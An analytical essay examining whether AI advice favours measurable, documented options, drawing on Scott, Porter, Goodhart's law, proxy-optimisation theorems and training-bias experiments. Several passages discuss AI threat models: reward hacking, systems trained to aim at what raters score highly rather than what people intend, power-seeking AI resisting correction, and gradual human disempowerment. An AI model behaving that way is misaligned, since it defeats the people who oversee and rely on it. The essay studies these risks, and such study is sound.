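# Whether AI advice favours options that can be measured, documented and standardised

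## The hypothesis and the critique of measurement behind it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now advise people on what to buy, whom to hire, which treatment to ask about and how to spend a budget. One hypothesis is that this advice favours options whose merits can be counted, written down or judged by a uniform rule, and that this one bias explains many seemingly unrelated tendencies of the models. Nobody appears to have stated or tested the hypothesis as a whole. It combines an old critique of measurement, rooted in political science, history, law and philosophy, with recent experiments that are each relevant to part of it.

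Suppose a school can pay for one new programme, and the head teacher describes two options to a language model and asks which to fund. One is a tutoring scheme whose provider has published test-score gains from other schools. The other is a mentoring scheme in which retired people from the neighbourhood spend an hour a week with pupils who have stopped attending. The only evidence for the mentoring is what the head teacher knows about the mentors and about which pupils came back. If the model recommends the tutoring, that alone does not show a bias, since published gains are evidence and good advisers follow evidence. The hypothesis is that the model would still lean towards the tutoring if the head teacher's account gave equally good reason to expect results from the mentoring.

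A legibility tilt is the weight an adviser gives to legible options beyond what the evidence for them justifies. In principle it can be measured. Where the evidence favours neither of two schemes, an even-handed adviser would pick each half the time, so an adviser that picks the more legible one, the tutoring, 52 times in 100 has a tilt of two percentage points. In practice it is hard to establish that neither scheme is favoured, because thin evidence makes a forecast less certain, and a school that can't risk a failure has a legitimate reason to prefer the more certain option.

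### What counts as legible

Legibility is the ease with which an outsider can measure, record and compare something without local knowledge. The term comes from *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott's history of how governments came to know the land and people they ruled. In Scott's account, the facts that officials work with serve an official interest, are written down, stay fixed over time, can be aggregated across many cases and follow a standard scale. Three properties matter most for advice. An option is measurable if someone can put a number on its merits, documentable if a written record can convey those merits to a person who was not there, and standardisable if people can judge it by the same rule as options from elsewhere.

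These properties usually occur together, but not always. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter: the hide, an old English unit of land equal to whatever would support an average family. Locals could measure land in hides, but distant officials could not, because a hide was small in a fertile valley and large on poor ground, and only people who knew the place could say how large. An acre is the same size whatever the quality of the land, so it suits distant officials better. A teacher's comments on a pupil can be documented, but they follow no common scale. Something can also be standardised without being a quantity. In Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott describes a Connecticut road that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. The state calls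 it Route 77, which doesn't measure anything about the road but lets an ambulance dispatcher find it.

So an experiment showing that models give too much weight to numbers would not by itself be evidence that they do the same with paperwork or uniform rules.

### Three claims that can fail separately

The modest claim is that a legibility tilt exists in at least one kind of decision, meaning that models favour the legible option there more than the evidence warrants. A stronger claim is that models lean this way across many kinds of decision. A model might prefer the product with the higher rating, the applicant with certificates over the one a colleague vouches for, or the treatment with trial data over the one that suits the patient's habits. Each such repeatable lean is a tendency, and tendencies have a common sign when many of them favour legible options, whatever their causes. The strongest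 claim is that the tendencies have a common cause, meaning that changing one underlying source would change them all.

A model's preferences for ratings, certificates and trials could all lean the same way without sharing a cause. It could have learned to favour ratings from shopping sites, certificates from hiring manuals and trials from medical guidelines, in which case correcting one preference would leave the others unchanged. A single cause could also push advice in different directions. For example, a model that goes along with whatever the user stresses would favour the tutoring for a head who quotes scores and the mentoring for a head who tells stories about pupils.

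The leans can accumulate, so that schools, hospitals and councils all drift the same way, as long as they share a direction, even if their causes differ. A developer could correct them all with one change only if they had a common cause. Someone who worries about the drift could therefore be right even if nobody finds a single mechanism behind it.

### The critique of measurement

Scott's central example is the scientific forestry that officials in Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800. The crown wanted revenue, and its foresters reduced the forest to one number, the yearly yield of saleable timber. They sorted trees into five size classes, estimated the wood in each class by treating a trunk as a cone, counted the trees on a sample plot and used tables to work out how much to cut. They left out whatever brought the crown no money, including leaves that villagers fed to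 cattle, bark for medicine and tanning, twigs for kindling, and nearly all the other plants and animals.

In Scott's account in Cato Unbound, foresters then made the forest match this partial description. They planted Norway spruce or Scotch pine of a single age in straight rows and cleared the undergrowth. For almost a century yields were steady and costs low. Then the soil built up by the old forest was exhausted, growth fell, and foresters had to buy fertiliser and reintroduce the birds, insects and mammals that had disappeared. This delay matters for testing advice, because an audit that relied on the foresters' own measure would have found no fault for decades.

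People also adapt to the measure. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, as a proxy for size. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as they could, which harmed their health for more than a century. Economists would call this an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

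Scott uses the Greek word mētis for the knowledge that such schemes discard, which a person can learn only from practice. He argues that every organisation depends on it, and his evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees can bring production almost to a halt by following the written rules exactly and doing nothing more. The head's sense of which pupil would take to which mentor is knowledge of this kind.

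Scott argued that administrative simplification led to great disasters, such as Soviet collectivisation and forced resettlement in Tanzania, only when combined with a utopian faith in planning, an authoritarian state and a civil society too weak to resist. He did not oppose measurement itself. A language model that gives advice has no authority over the head, who can ignore it. The forestry story therefore applies only in part. A narrow measure can still omit a great deal without anyone noticing for a long time, but AI advice lacks the coercion that turned such omissions into catastrophe.

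Rulers want numbers in order to govern at a distance. Many experts think numbers are a poor substitute for judgement, but supply them anyway. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, argues that they do so out of weakness. A profession that the public distrusts can't simply appeal to its own judgement, as a trusted one can, so it falls back on rules that any outsider can check. Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance" because experts can use numbers to persuade people who share no background with them.

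His fullest case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A law of 1936 required the Corps to find that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs, but the law caused no abrupt change in how the engineers worked. Opponents had more effect on their work. Utility companies and railways, which stood to lose business, sent representatives to congressional hearings to challenge the Corps's figures. In California, the Corps and the rival Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River. Their methods of counting benefits gave contradictory answers, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. The eventual remedy was a uniform method, which left the agencies less free to use their own judgement.

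Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024), which discusses Porter's history *Trust in Numbers*, recounts how nineteenth-century British actuaries resisted uniform rules of calculation. They told a parliamentary committee that no fixed procedure could separate a sound insurance company from one about to fail, and they feared that uniform rules might produce "uniform errors". The actuaries were clearly self-interested, but they had a point, because a bad rule produces the same error everywhere it is used, while actuaries using their own judgement will err in different directions.

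Porter's account applies to a language model only indirectly, because a model has no professional standing to protect. The head teacher has to protect hers because she answers to governors and parents, and she can defend a published test gain more easily than an impression. If people like advice they can defend, and developers train models on what people like, this pressure could reach the model through its users. This is a conjecture about training and needs separate evidence.

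Numbers may also distort a judgement when nobody is on the defensive. Laurence Tribe, an American legal scholar, argued this in 1971 against a proposal by Finkelstein and Fairley, a lawyer and a statistician, that jurors should use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In their example, a palm print like the defendant's is found on the knife used in a murder. Suppose the jurors initially put the probability of his guilt at 0.25, and one person in a thousand has such a print. The theorem raises the probability to 0.997. Tribe pointed out that this calculation leaves out two possibilities: a guilty person might have worn gloves or wiped the knife, and somebody might have framed an innocent person. If each of these has a probability of 0.1, the result drops to about 0.75.

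Nobody has any data on the gloves or the framing, and Tribe surmised that the two scholars overlooked the framing because it fitted badly into their formula. He concluded that hard variables dwarf soft ones, and that quantifying only some of the considerations may lead to more mistakes than quantifying none. He did not object to mathematical analysis, which he used in his own correction, and he allowed that trained decision-makers might resist the pull of numbers. Unlike the worked examples his case rests on, an experiment can settle how much weight people or models actually give to a figure placed next to a description.

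Nguyen shifts the problem from how people weigh evidence to how they choose their aims. He defines value capture as what happens when someone whose values are rich or still forming adopts an explicit, usually simplified version of them unchanged, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. His small example is a couple on holiday in Europe who would not go to the opera because it offered too few steps for their step-counting Fitbits. His larger one is the ranking of American law schools by *US News and World Report*. Applicants used to ask what they wanted from a legal education, and schools pursued different missions. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied online discussions among applicants, found that the ranking came to dominate most applicants' choices after the magazine introduced it. Schools that kept to a mission the formula didn't measure fell in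 the ranking, then lost donations and applicants, and most of them gave up the mission.

Nguyen does not count every use of a metric as capture. A person who uses a step count as a rough guide to health, and drops it when it stops helping, is still in control. The kind of capture most relevant to advice is what he calls application capture, in which people go on describing their values in the old words but use a metric to settle what those words mean in practice. The school may still want confident pupils. But if the adviser treats "which scheme works?" as though it meant "which scheme raises scores?", higher scores have become the aim before any schemes are compared, and comparing them carefully will not bring confidence back into consideration.

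These writers agree that the error favours what can be measured, but they explain it differently. Scott traces it to administration at a distance, Porter to distrust, Tribe to the convenience of calculation, and Nguyen to the comfort of a ready-made goal. The pull towards the measurable may therefore have no single cause in human institutions, which is a reason not to assume too quickly that it has one in models that learned from what those institutions wrote.

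### What legibility protects

The economist Brad DeLong replied directly to Scott's critique in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps. And Sometimes*. He answers "perhaps" and "sometimes" to the suggestion that local knowledge and arrangements shield people from a blundering state. In his example, the emperor Justinian complained in AD 542 that great landowners were luring away soldiers the state had trained and paid, and using them as enforcers on their estates. Justinian could not see into the countryside well enough to stop it. A tenant named Anoup, whose cattle had died and who had fallen into debt, called himself a "wretched slave", though he was not one, in a letter to his landlord Flavius Apion, who had headed the emperor's own bureaucracy. The state's poor view of the countryside protected the landlord but did nothing for the tenant. DeLong also grants that a state that can see its society clearly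 may turn on it.

Scott's book gives examples of measurement both helping and harming people. A network of sample hospitals allowed the Center for Disease Control in Atlanta to identify toxic shock syndrome, Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. In 1941, under Nazi occupation, the Amsterdam statistics office produced a map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. The map guided the round-up of the city's Jews, 65,000 of whom the occupiers eventually deported. Scott remarks that the same knowledge could in principle have been used to feed them.

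The other half of the reply concerns fair treatment. In the interview *The Greatest Number*, Florin and Porter consider a welfare office whose staff hand out benefits according to their own sense of who is in need. Even without ill will, staff may respond to the suffering of people near to them, and people whom others see as different will do worst. A rule that ignores circumstances at least does so for everyone. Despite his doubts about numbers, Porter says that strict rules enforce a kind of equality, though he would still let professionals temper them with discretion.

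A head who funds the mentoring because she knows the mentors may be drawing on mētis or doing a favour for friends, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Published scores give parents something to check and a way to object. Good advice should therefore give some preference to options that can be measured and documented when the decision-maker is accountable to others. An experimenter has to allow for this justified preference before treating any further preference as bias.

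### Why a shared direction would matter

Suppose that the tilt in any one kind of decision is small, typically a couple of points one way or the other. Whether that is harmless depends on how tilts combine. Picture all the models that a developer might have trained. With a different random starting point, a different mixture of text or different people rating the answers, each tilt would have come out somewhat higher or lower. Let σ be the standard deviation of a tilt across these possible models, the same for every kind of decision, and let ρ be the correlation between the tilts in any two kinds. The average tilt over n kinds of decision then has a standard deviation of

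σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

The formula follows because the variance of an average equals the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by n². There are n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρσ².

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a model's tilts have a standard deviation (σ) of 2 points across 20 kinds of decision (n). If the tilts are independent, their correlation (ρ) is zero and the average tilt has a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. Most of the tilts cancel, because a model that leans towards certificates in hiring is as likely as not to lean away from ratings in shopping. If ρ is 0.3, the standard deviation of the average is about 1.16 points, more than two and a half times as large. As n grows, the independent figure shrinks towards zero, but the correlated one never falls below σ√ρ, which is about 1.10 points here. If the average tilts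 follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that a model's average reaches two points in either direction is below one in 100,000 when the tilts are independent and about one in twelve when they are correlated. Real tilts could be larger or smaller than those assumed here.

The spread is across models that could have been trained, and no one gets advice from the average of them. A few developers train a few models, and one model may answer the same question for thousands of schools. A human consultant who overvalues test scores misleads the schools that hire her, but other consultants make different errors. Copies of one model all share whatever bias that model happened to get, so the actuaries' complaint about uniform errors applies here too.

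The calculation above assumed that the tilts centre on zero, but tilts with a common sign do not. If training pushes each of the 20 tilts towards the legible option by one point on average, the expected overall lean is one point, however many kinds of decision there are and however weak the correlation between them. Even with independent tilts, about 99 in 100 of the possible models would lean towards the legible overall, so tilts can accumulate without a common cause. Factor models, the statistical tools that infer a hidden variable from correlations, would miss a source that acts with equal strength in every AI model, because it raises all the tilts together and leaves no correlation across models.

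Small biases that add up fit into a wider argument about how people could lose influence over their own institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need human labour and thought to function. Both kinds of human influence weaken as AI takes over more of the work, including decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, so people could lose influence without a sudden seizure of power. The paper considers the outcome worst if the systems drift from human interests in a correlated way. It also suggests that once AI systems create, select and pass on culture, whatever they understand and transmit most easily may become more common.

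Kulveit and colleagues do not rest their case on measurement, and it could hold even if models had no legibility tilt. Such a tilt would add one route to the outcome they describe. The school that funds the tutoring gathers more test scores, so the next school to ask for advice finds more data in favour of tutoring and still none for mentoring. After a few rounds the mentors have left, though nobody ever judged their work worthless. The Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* explicitly connects Scott's ideas to AI. It argues that officials once had to make the world legible themselves, and that people now delegate that job to software, which may produce a picture that the person nominally in charge cannot read. It relies on examples such as ghost kitchens and music recommendations, so it offers an analogy rather than a measurement of what models advise.

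If models do have this lean, training is the obvious place to look for the cause. In pretraining, developers fit a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In preference training, they adjust it towards answers that human or AI judges rate more highly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and each update strengthens whatever earned a high score, often from an automatic check of whether an answer is correct or a test is passed. The writing, the judges and the checks could each favour measurable options for different reasons, so the lean could have several causes. Or one stage could cause nearly all of it, in which case changing that stage would shift the advice on ratings, certificates and school programmes together.

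## What is lost when a decision rests on a partial measure

The harm from favouring what can be measured depends on how people use the measure. A head teacher who glances at test-score gains before choosing a programme risks little, but a school that pays its teachers by test scores, or picks every programme by them for ten years, risks much more. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have analysed several such cases mathematically, but nearly all their results concern someone who tries to maximise a measure.

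### Four ways a measure can fail

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked of British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. People have since stretched this remark, now called Goodhart's law, to cover almost any target that backfires. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways the link can break between a goal and its proxy, the quantity measured in its place.

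Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A scheme's published test gain depends on both its quality and the luck of its trial, so the scheme at the top of a list has probably had some luck. If luck accounts for half the variation in published gains, a scheme with a published gain ten points above the average will typically deliver only about five points more than average, and a model's recommendation based on the ten-point figure will overstate the benefit. This happens with any inexact measure. The top scheme may still be the best choice if all the scores are equally noisy. But if one scheme was tested on 12 pupils and the others on 2,000 each, the small trial is the most likely to come top by luck alone.

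Extremal Goodhart occurs when a decision pushes a proxy beyond the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. For example, a model might recommend ten hours of tutoring a week because more tutoring goes with better results among schools that offer one to three hours.

Causal Goodhart arises when acting on a measure breaks its link to the goal. Pupils who attend regularly tend to be happier at school, so a model recommends prizes for attendance, which bring pupils in without making them happier. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. Once tutoring companies learn that AI advisers favour published gains, they can enrol pupils who were going to improve anyway.

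The regressional and extremal forms can occur whenever someone picks from the available options by score. The causal form requires an intervention, and the adversarial form requires another party who responds to the measure. So a model that only ranks schemes by their published gains, and has no stake in the result, can still lead a school into regressional and extremal errors.

### Measures that leave something out

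A measure can also be accurate about one part of a job and leave out the rest. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed a debate at the time over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

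In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and, apart from pay, cares only about the total effort. The employer can measure one task, perhaps imperfectly, but cannot measure the other at all. The employer pays a fixed wage plus α times the measured result. Because the worker enjoys working up to a point, they will put in some effort for a fixed wage alone and divide it however the employer asks.

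If the unmeasured task is essential, so that the whole job is worthless without it, the best α is exactly zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Any positive α, however small, lets the worker earn more by moving all effort to the measured task, which leaves the employer with nothing of value. A negative α makes the worker abandon the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home renovation contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The householder also wants courtesy and attention to detail, and can't write either into a contract.

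The result is this strong because the two tasks compete for the same effort. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach the higher ones, the case for rewarding test scores would be stronger. As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the others into another, so that a bonus for the first kind takes no effort away from the second. A school could do something similar by giving the mentoring its own budget, so that it never competes with the tutoring on scores.

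Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, replace the worker with an AI system. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. In their first theorem, they prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could raise its score by moving resources from that attribute to one in the objective, so the state would not be final.

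Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The best combination is five of each, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and the other two can't fall below zero, it ends with about seven of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.14. In their simulation, the total first rises, then levels off and falls, whichever two attributes the system maximises.

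A second theorem gives a condition under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, the set of feasible states that are still good enough must be bounded, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is too weak, because in practice an omitted attribute may have a floor that stops the damage early, and also too strong, because it excludes any scale of value with a lowest point, although proxies can do harm on such scales too.

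Neth illustrates the first complaint with a world whose true value is the sum of its happiness, x, and its beauty, y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. If x and y both began at 2, true value rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, but if both began at 3, it falls sharply, from 6 to 4.25.

His own condition, Actual Balance, identifies the second kind of case. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy drives omitted attributes to their minimum, so the result must then be worse than today. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best feasible state keep some omitted attribute above its minimum. If only this weaker condition holds, maximising the proxy misses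 the best outcome but may still improve on the present, which could be reason enough for a struggling school to do it.

These results concern the long run, and Neth notes that they don't show how quickly a proxy becomes harmful. One of his remedies is to stop when things start to get worse, which requires someone who can tell without relying on the measure. For most of a century, Scott's foresters had no warning that things were getting worse.

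The harm from a partial measure also depends on how strongly a system optimises it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits a flaw in its objective, have been harmless. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to produce a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. An adviser whose recommendations people can refuse is nearer the safe end of this range.

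### What a mild tilt costs

The theorems about omitted attributes concern objectives that give the unmeasured no weight at all. An adviser is more likely to give it some weight, but too little. Suppose a school has 100 units of money to divide between work whose results it can measure, m, and work whose results it can't, u. Both bring diminishing returns, and the true value of a split is

√m + √u, where m + u = 100.

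The adviser gives the unmeasured part a weight w and recommends the split that maximises √m + w√u. An even-handed adviser has w = 1, and a lower w means a legibility tilt. At the recommended split, moving a little money either way leaves the adviser's total unchanged, so 1/(2√m) = w/(2√u), which gives u = w²m. The measured part therefore receives 100/(1 + w²), and the true value of the split is 10(1 + w)/√(1 + w²).

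| Weight on unmeasured work (w) | Measured work gets | Unmeasured work gets | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 | none |
| 0.9 | 55.2 | 44.8 | 14.12 | about 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 | about 5% |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 | about 29% |

Taking a tenth off the weight moves about five units of money and loses almost no value, because near the best split a unit does nearly as much good on either side. For small tilts the loss is roughly (1 − w)²/8, so halving the tilt cuts the loss to a quarter. Ignoring the unmeasured work completely loses only 29% of the value, the same proportion as in the content example. The loss is this low partly because the formula treats measured work as valuable on its own. If the unmeasured work were essential, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, ignoring it would lose all the value.

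So a mild tilt does little harm when the school can divide a single budget freely. It can do more harm when the school must choose only one programme. Suppose the mentoring is worth 10 and the tutoring 9.2. An adviser with w = 0.9 values the mentoring at 9 and recommends the tutoring, so the school loses 8% of the value it could have had.

Over many unrelated choices the average loss is again small, because a mild tilt changes only choices between nearly equal options. If measured and unmeasured merits follow independent bell curves of the same width, the formula for the budget also applies here, so the adviser with w = 0.9 gets about 99.9% of the possible gain over choosing at random. But choices are often related. If thousands of schools face the same close choice between the same two programmes and consult copies of the same model, they all lose the 8%. The mentoring also gets no money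 at any of these schools, whereas it would have received 45 units in every 100 if the budget could be divided.

Repetition can turn a small tilt into a large one even when the budget is divisible. Suppose each year the adviser infers the school's priorities from last year's budget, then cuts the weight of the unmeasured work by a tenth. Starting from an even split, w falls to 0.9 after one year, 0.35 after ten and 0.12 after twenty. The annual loss grows from 0.1% to 10% and then to 21%, although each budget looks like a modest adjustment to the one before. If the adviser started from the school's real priorities every year, the loss would stay at 0.1%.

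An optimiser that looks far ahead may neglect the end even without the repeated discount. The main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has an agent that can reach a valuable end by way of a means, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can do so again. If the proxy gives the means a twentieth of the reward for the end, an agent that maximises its average reward stays at the means for ever. Similarly, someone who wanted good exam results, but also gave practice tests a little credit of their own, could in principle end up with a school that only runs practice tests. This requires an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, and a model that answers one head teacher's question is not obviously doing that.

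### Does machine learning favour measurable goals?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning would make losses of this kind much larger. In his first example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But no quick test shows whether someone has helped Bob judge if Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. The same difference exists between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

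Measurable goals have always been easier to pursue than others, and Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap. It can try an enormous number of strategies and keep whatever scores well, which strengthens the institutional pressures that already favour measurable goals. In his scenario, people at first notice the failures and improve the proxies. Eventually the systems become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, so people leave the repairs to more trial and error, which also pursues a measurable objective. People keep getting richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

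In a comment on the post, Tobias Baumann objected that people and organisations already optimise for what is easy to measure. He thought AI's difficulty with hard-to-measure goals was a limitation of current methods, which a generally intelligent system should be able to overcome. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this weakness, but he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. He suggested that overcoming the weakness would in some sense require solving the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

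Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, extended this objection by arguing that a system that understands the world doesn't have to work by trial and error. Developers will probably train it to follow instructions on short tasks. If it also follows them on long ones, there is no particular reason to expect it to follow an instruction such as "raise scores" more readily than one such as "help these pupils". Institutions can also study a deployed system far more carefully than developers can check each answer in training, so they may notice when it improves the measure at the expense of the goal.

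Christiano answers that the developers do the trial and error. They can't see what a system is aiming at, so they keep the systems whose behaviour they rate highly. A system that aims to do what people will rate highly is at least as likely to be kept as one that aims to do what they meant, and the two may behave differently only later, on tasks where the ratings are wrong. He regards it as an open empirical question which of these aims training would produce.

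Ngo is surely right that a lack of understanding is not the obstacle to good advice. Current models can explain at length why a mentor might matter to a child who has stopped attending school, and still recommend the tutoring too often. A model's ability to describe unmeasured benefits is therefore poor evidence of how much weight it gives them.

Critics have also doubted whether Christiano's scenario differs from the older worry about AI systems that seek power. Societies do correct bad proxies. They tax pollution that isn't counted in profits, and YouTube changed a recommendation system that had maximised clicks. The harm would become permanent only if something prevented the correction, and an AI system that resists changes to itself is an obvious candidate. Christiano later accepted much of this. A comment on his post quotes him as treating the catastrophic versions as a subset of "misaligned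 power-seeking". Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to resist that conclusion, since on their account people could lose the ability to correct the system simply because it no longer depends on their work.

In a milder version, AI is less useful for problems that give no quick feedback, such as improving a government. Christiano counts this as a missed opportunity rather than a catastrophe. If AI advice to schools favours options that can be measured, documented and standardised, that is also the milder kind of problem unless the effect accumulates, and it can happen without an AI system that seeks power.

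### Leaning without a target

Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker wants the bonus, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system raises its score as far as it can. But a language model that recommends the tutoring may not be maximising any score. It could give figures extra weight because that is common in the writing it learned from, or because two numbers are easier to compare than two descriptions. Rewards from automatic checks during training might encourage the same habit without giving the model a measure to maximise when it advises a school.

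The theorems therefore give no reason to expect that models have a legibility tilt, and they overstate the effect of a mild one. Under the theorems, a system that maximises a proxy leaves the unmeasured work with nothing, whereas the adviser with w = 0.9 leaves it with 45 units. But the people who take the advice can still optimise for the proxy themselves. If a model persuades a council to judge its schools by test gains, and the council ties teachers' pay to those gains, teachers face the incentives that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, even though the model itself maximised nothing.

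A mild tilt is also harder to notice than a maximised proxy. When the mathematician George Dantzig had an IBM 701 work out his ideal diet, the first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he went back to a common-sense diet. A school that receives a budget with 55 units for tutoring, where 50 would have been best, has no such obvious sign that something is wrong.

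## How training and written reasoning could favour the measurable

A language model could acquire a legibility tilt from at least four sources: the text it learned to predict, ratings of its answers by people and models, practice on tasks a computer can mark, and the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anyone who wanted to remove the tilt would need to know which source was responsible, because turning off written reasoning can be as simple as changing a setting, whereas changing the training text means building a new model. The source also matters for the claim of a common cause, since written reasoning could affect every kind of advice at once, while the training text might favour measurable options in medicine but not in matters of friendship.

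### The written record

In pretraining, a model learns from what people have written down. A tutoring scheme like the one in the head teacher's choice produces plenty of writing, such as evaluations, brochures and funders' reports. The mentoring may have left only a rota on a noticeboard. A model will therefore have seen many accounts of schemes like the tutoring and few of schemes like the mentoring, however well the mentoring schemes work.

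The style of the writing could matter as well as the amount. People who write advice about budgets often have to defend it, as Porter's army engineers did, so they give reasons that an outsider can check. A model trained to continue such documents also learns which reasons usually come before a recommendation. Both effects are inferences from how pretraining works, not experimental findings.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, lend some support to the first. They compare large models to markets and bureaucracies, which compress more information than anyone could handle into useful summaries that lose detail. Models reproduce the patterns of their training text on average, so they tend to be most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare or new ones, such as that of one neighbourhood's retired volunteers.

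The comparison with bureaucracies also gives a reason to expect models to favour the measurable less than officials do. Scott's foresters had to simplify because no ministry could have used a separate description of every wood. Farrell and colleagues point out that large models can work at scale with cultural information that was previously too large and "inchoate" for that. A model can compare two head teachers' three-page accounts of which pupils came back and why, without either of them filling in a form. If officials standardised because they could process nothing else, a model that can process almost anything has less need to, though Farrell and colleagues do not draw this conclusion themselves. Even so, a model that can read an account may still give it too little weight, and the school's governors may keep asking for a number.

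If the training text causes a bias towards measurable options, the bias should already exist after pretraining, before anyone has rated an answer. It should also be strongest in fields where the written record most favours those options. A model might strongly favour the documented option in medicine, where formal trials are common, but hardly at all in advice about friendship, where most of the writing is personal. The model's tendencies would then favour the same kind of option in some fields, without any single source that a developer could change.

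In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran the kind of experiment needed to test the first of these predictions, but on other biases. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the set of instruction data originally paired with each. Instruction data consists of example requests and answers that developers use to teach a pretrained model to follow instructions. They trained each model on each set three times, with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases known from psychology. To test anchoring, for instance, they asked how much to allocate to some purpose, with or without first asking whether it should be more than 74%. The bias score was the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

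They then tested whether the models' lists of 32 scores grouped better by pretrained model or by instruction data. Their main measure was the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. It was 0.104 for groups that shared a pretrained model, 0.028 for groups that shared instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B fine-tuned by outside developers showed the same pattern. Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, although 0.104 indicates a loose grouping. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the difference between them could reflect more than their pretraining data.

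One of the 32 biases, the certainty effect, is closely related to the legibility tilt. It is the tendency to overvalue a sure outcome relative to a probable one. With its original instruction data, T5 had this bias (a score of 0.17) and OLMo had the opposite one (−0.13). After the swap, most versions kept the direction of their pretrained model. If a legibility tilt behaves the same way, it comes from pretraining, but it could favour legible options in one model and disfavour them in another. That would weaken the idea that written text as such produces the tilt, since both models learned from written text.

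The experiment stopped at instruction tuning, so it did not test preference training or reinforcement learning, either of which could change a bias further. Some biases were close to zero with one random seed and much larger with another, so a bias found in a single model may be partly due to chance.

### What raters reward

In preference training, raters typically compare two answers to the same question. A reward model learns to predict their judgements, so that its scores can be used in place of theirs. A rater with a few minutes can look up a published test gain from tutoring but can't find out whether retired neighbours will get on with pupils who have stopped attending school. If raters prefer reasons they can check, answers that recommend tutoring will score slightly higher.

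A slight preference may be enough. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the result that this kind of training approximates:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β sets how far the reward can move the model from where it began. In a choice between two schemes, training multiplies the odds of recommending the tutoring by exp(βd), where d is the difference in reward between the two recommendations. If the odds start even and βd is 0.08, the trained model recommends the tutoring 52 times in 100. If β is ten times larger and d is the same, it recommends the tutoring 69 times in 100. The original probability remains in the formula, so any lean from pretraining combines with whatever the raters add, and you can't tell from the final advice alone how much came from each.

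Researchers have measured many biases in reward models, but nearly all concern how an answer is written, not which option it recommends. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. The reward models preferred the version set out as a list 89.5% of the time. Human raters also favoured lists. In a sample of the data used to train the reward models, they chose the list-like answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had that structure. Jargon had only a small advantage in that sample, at 54.4%, but in the experiment the reward models disagreed with the human majority about jargon more than half the time.

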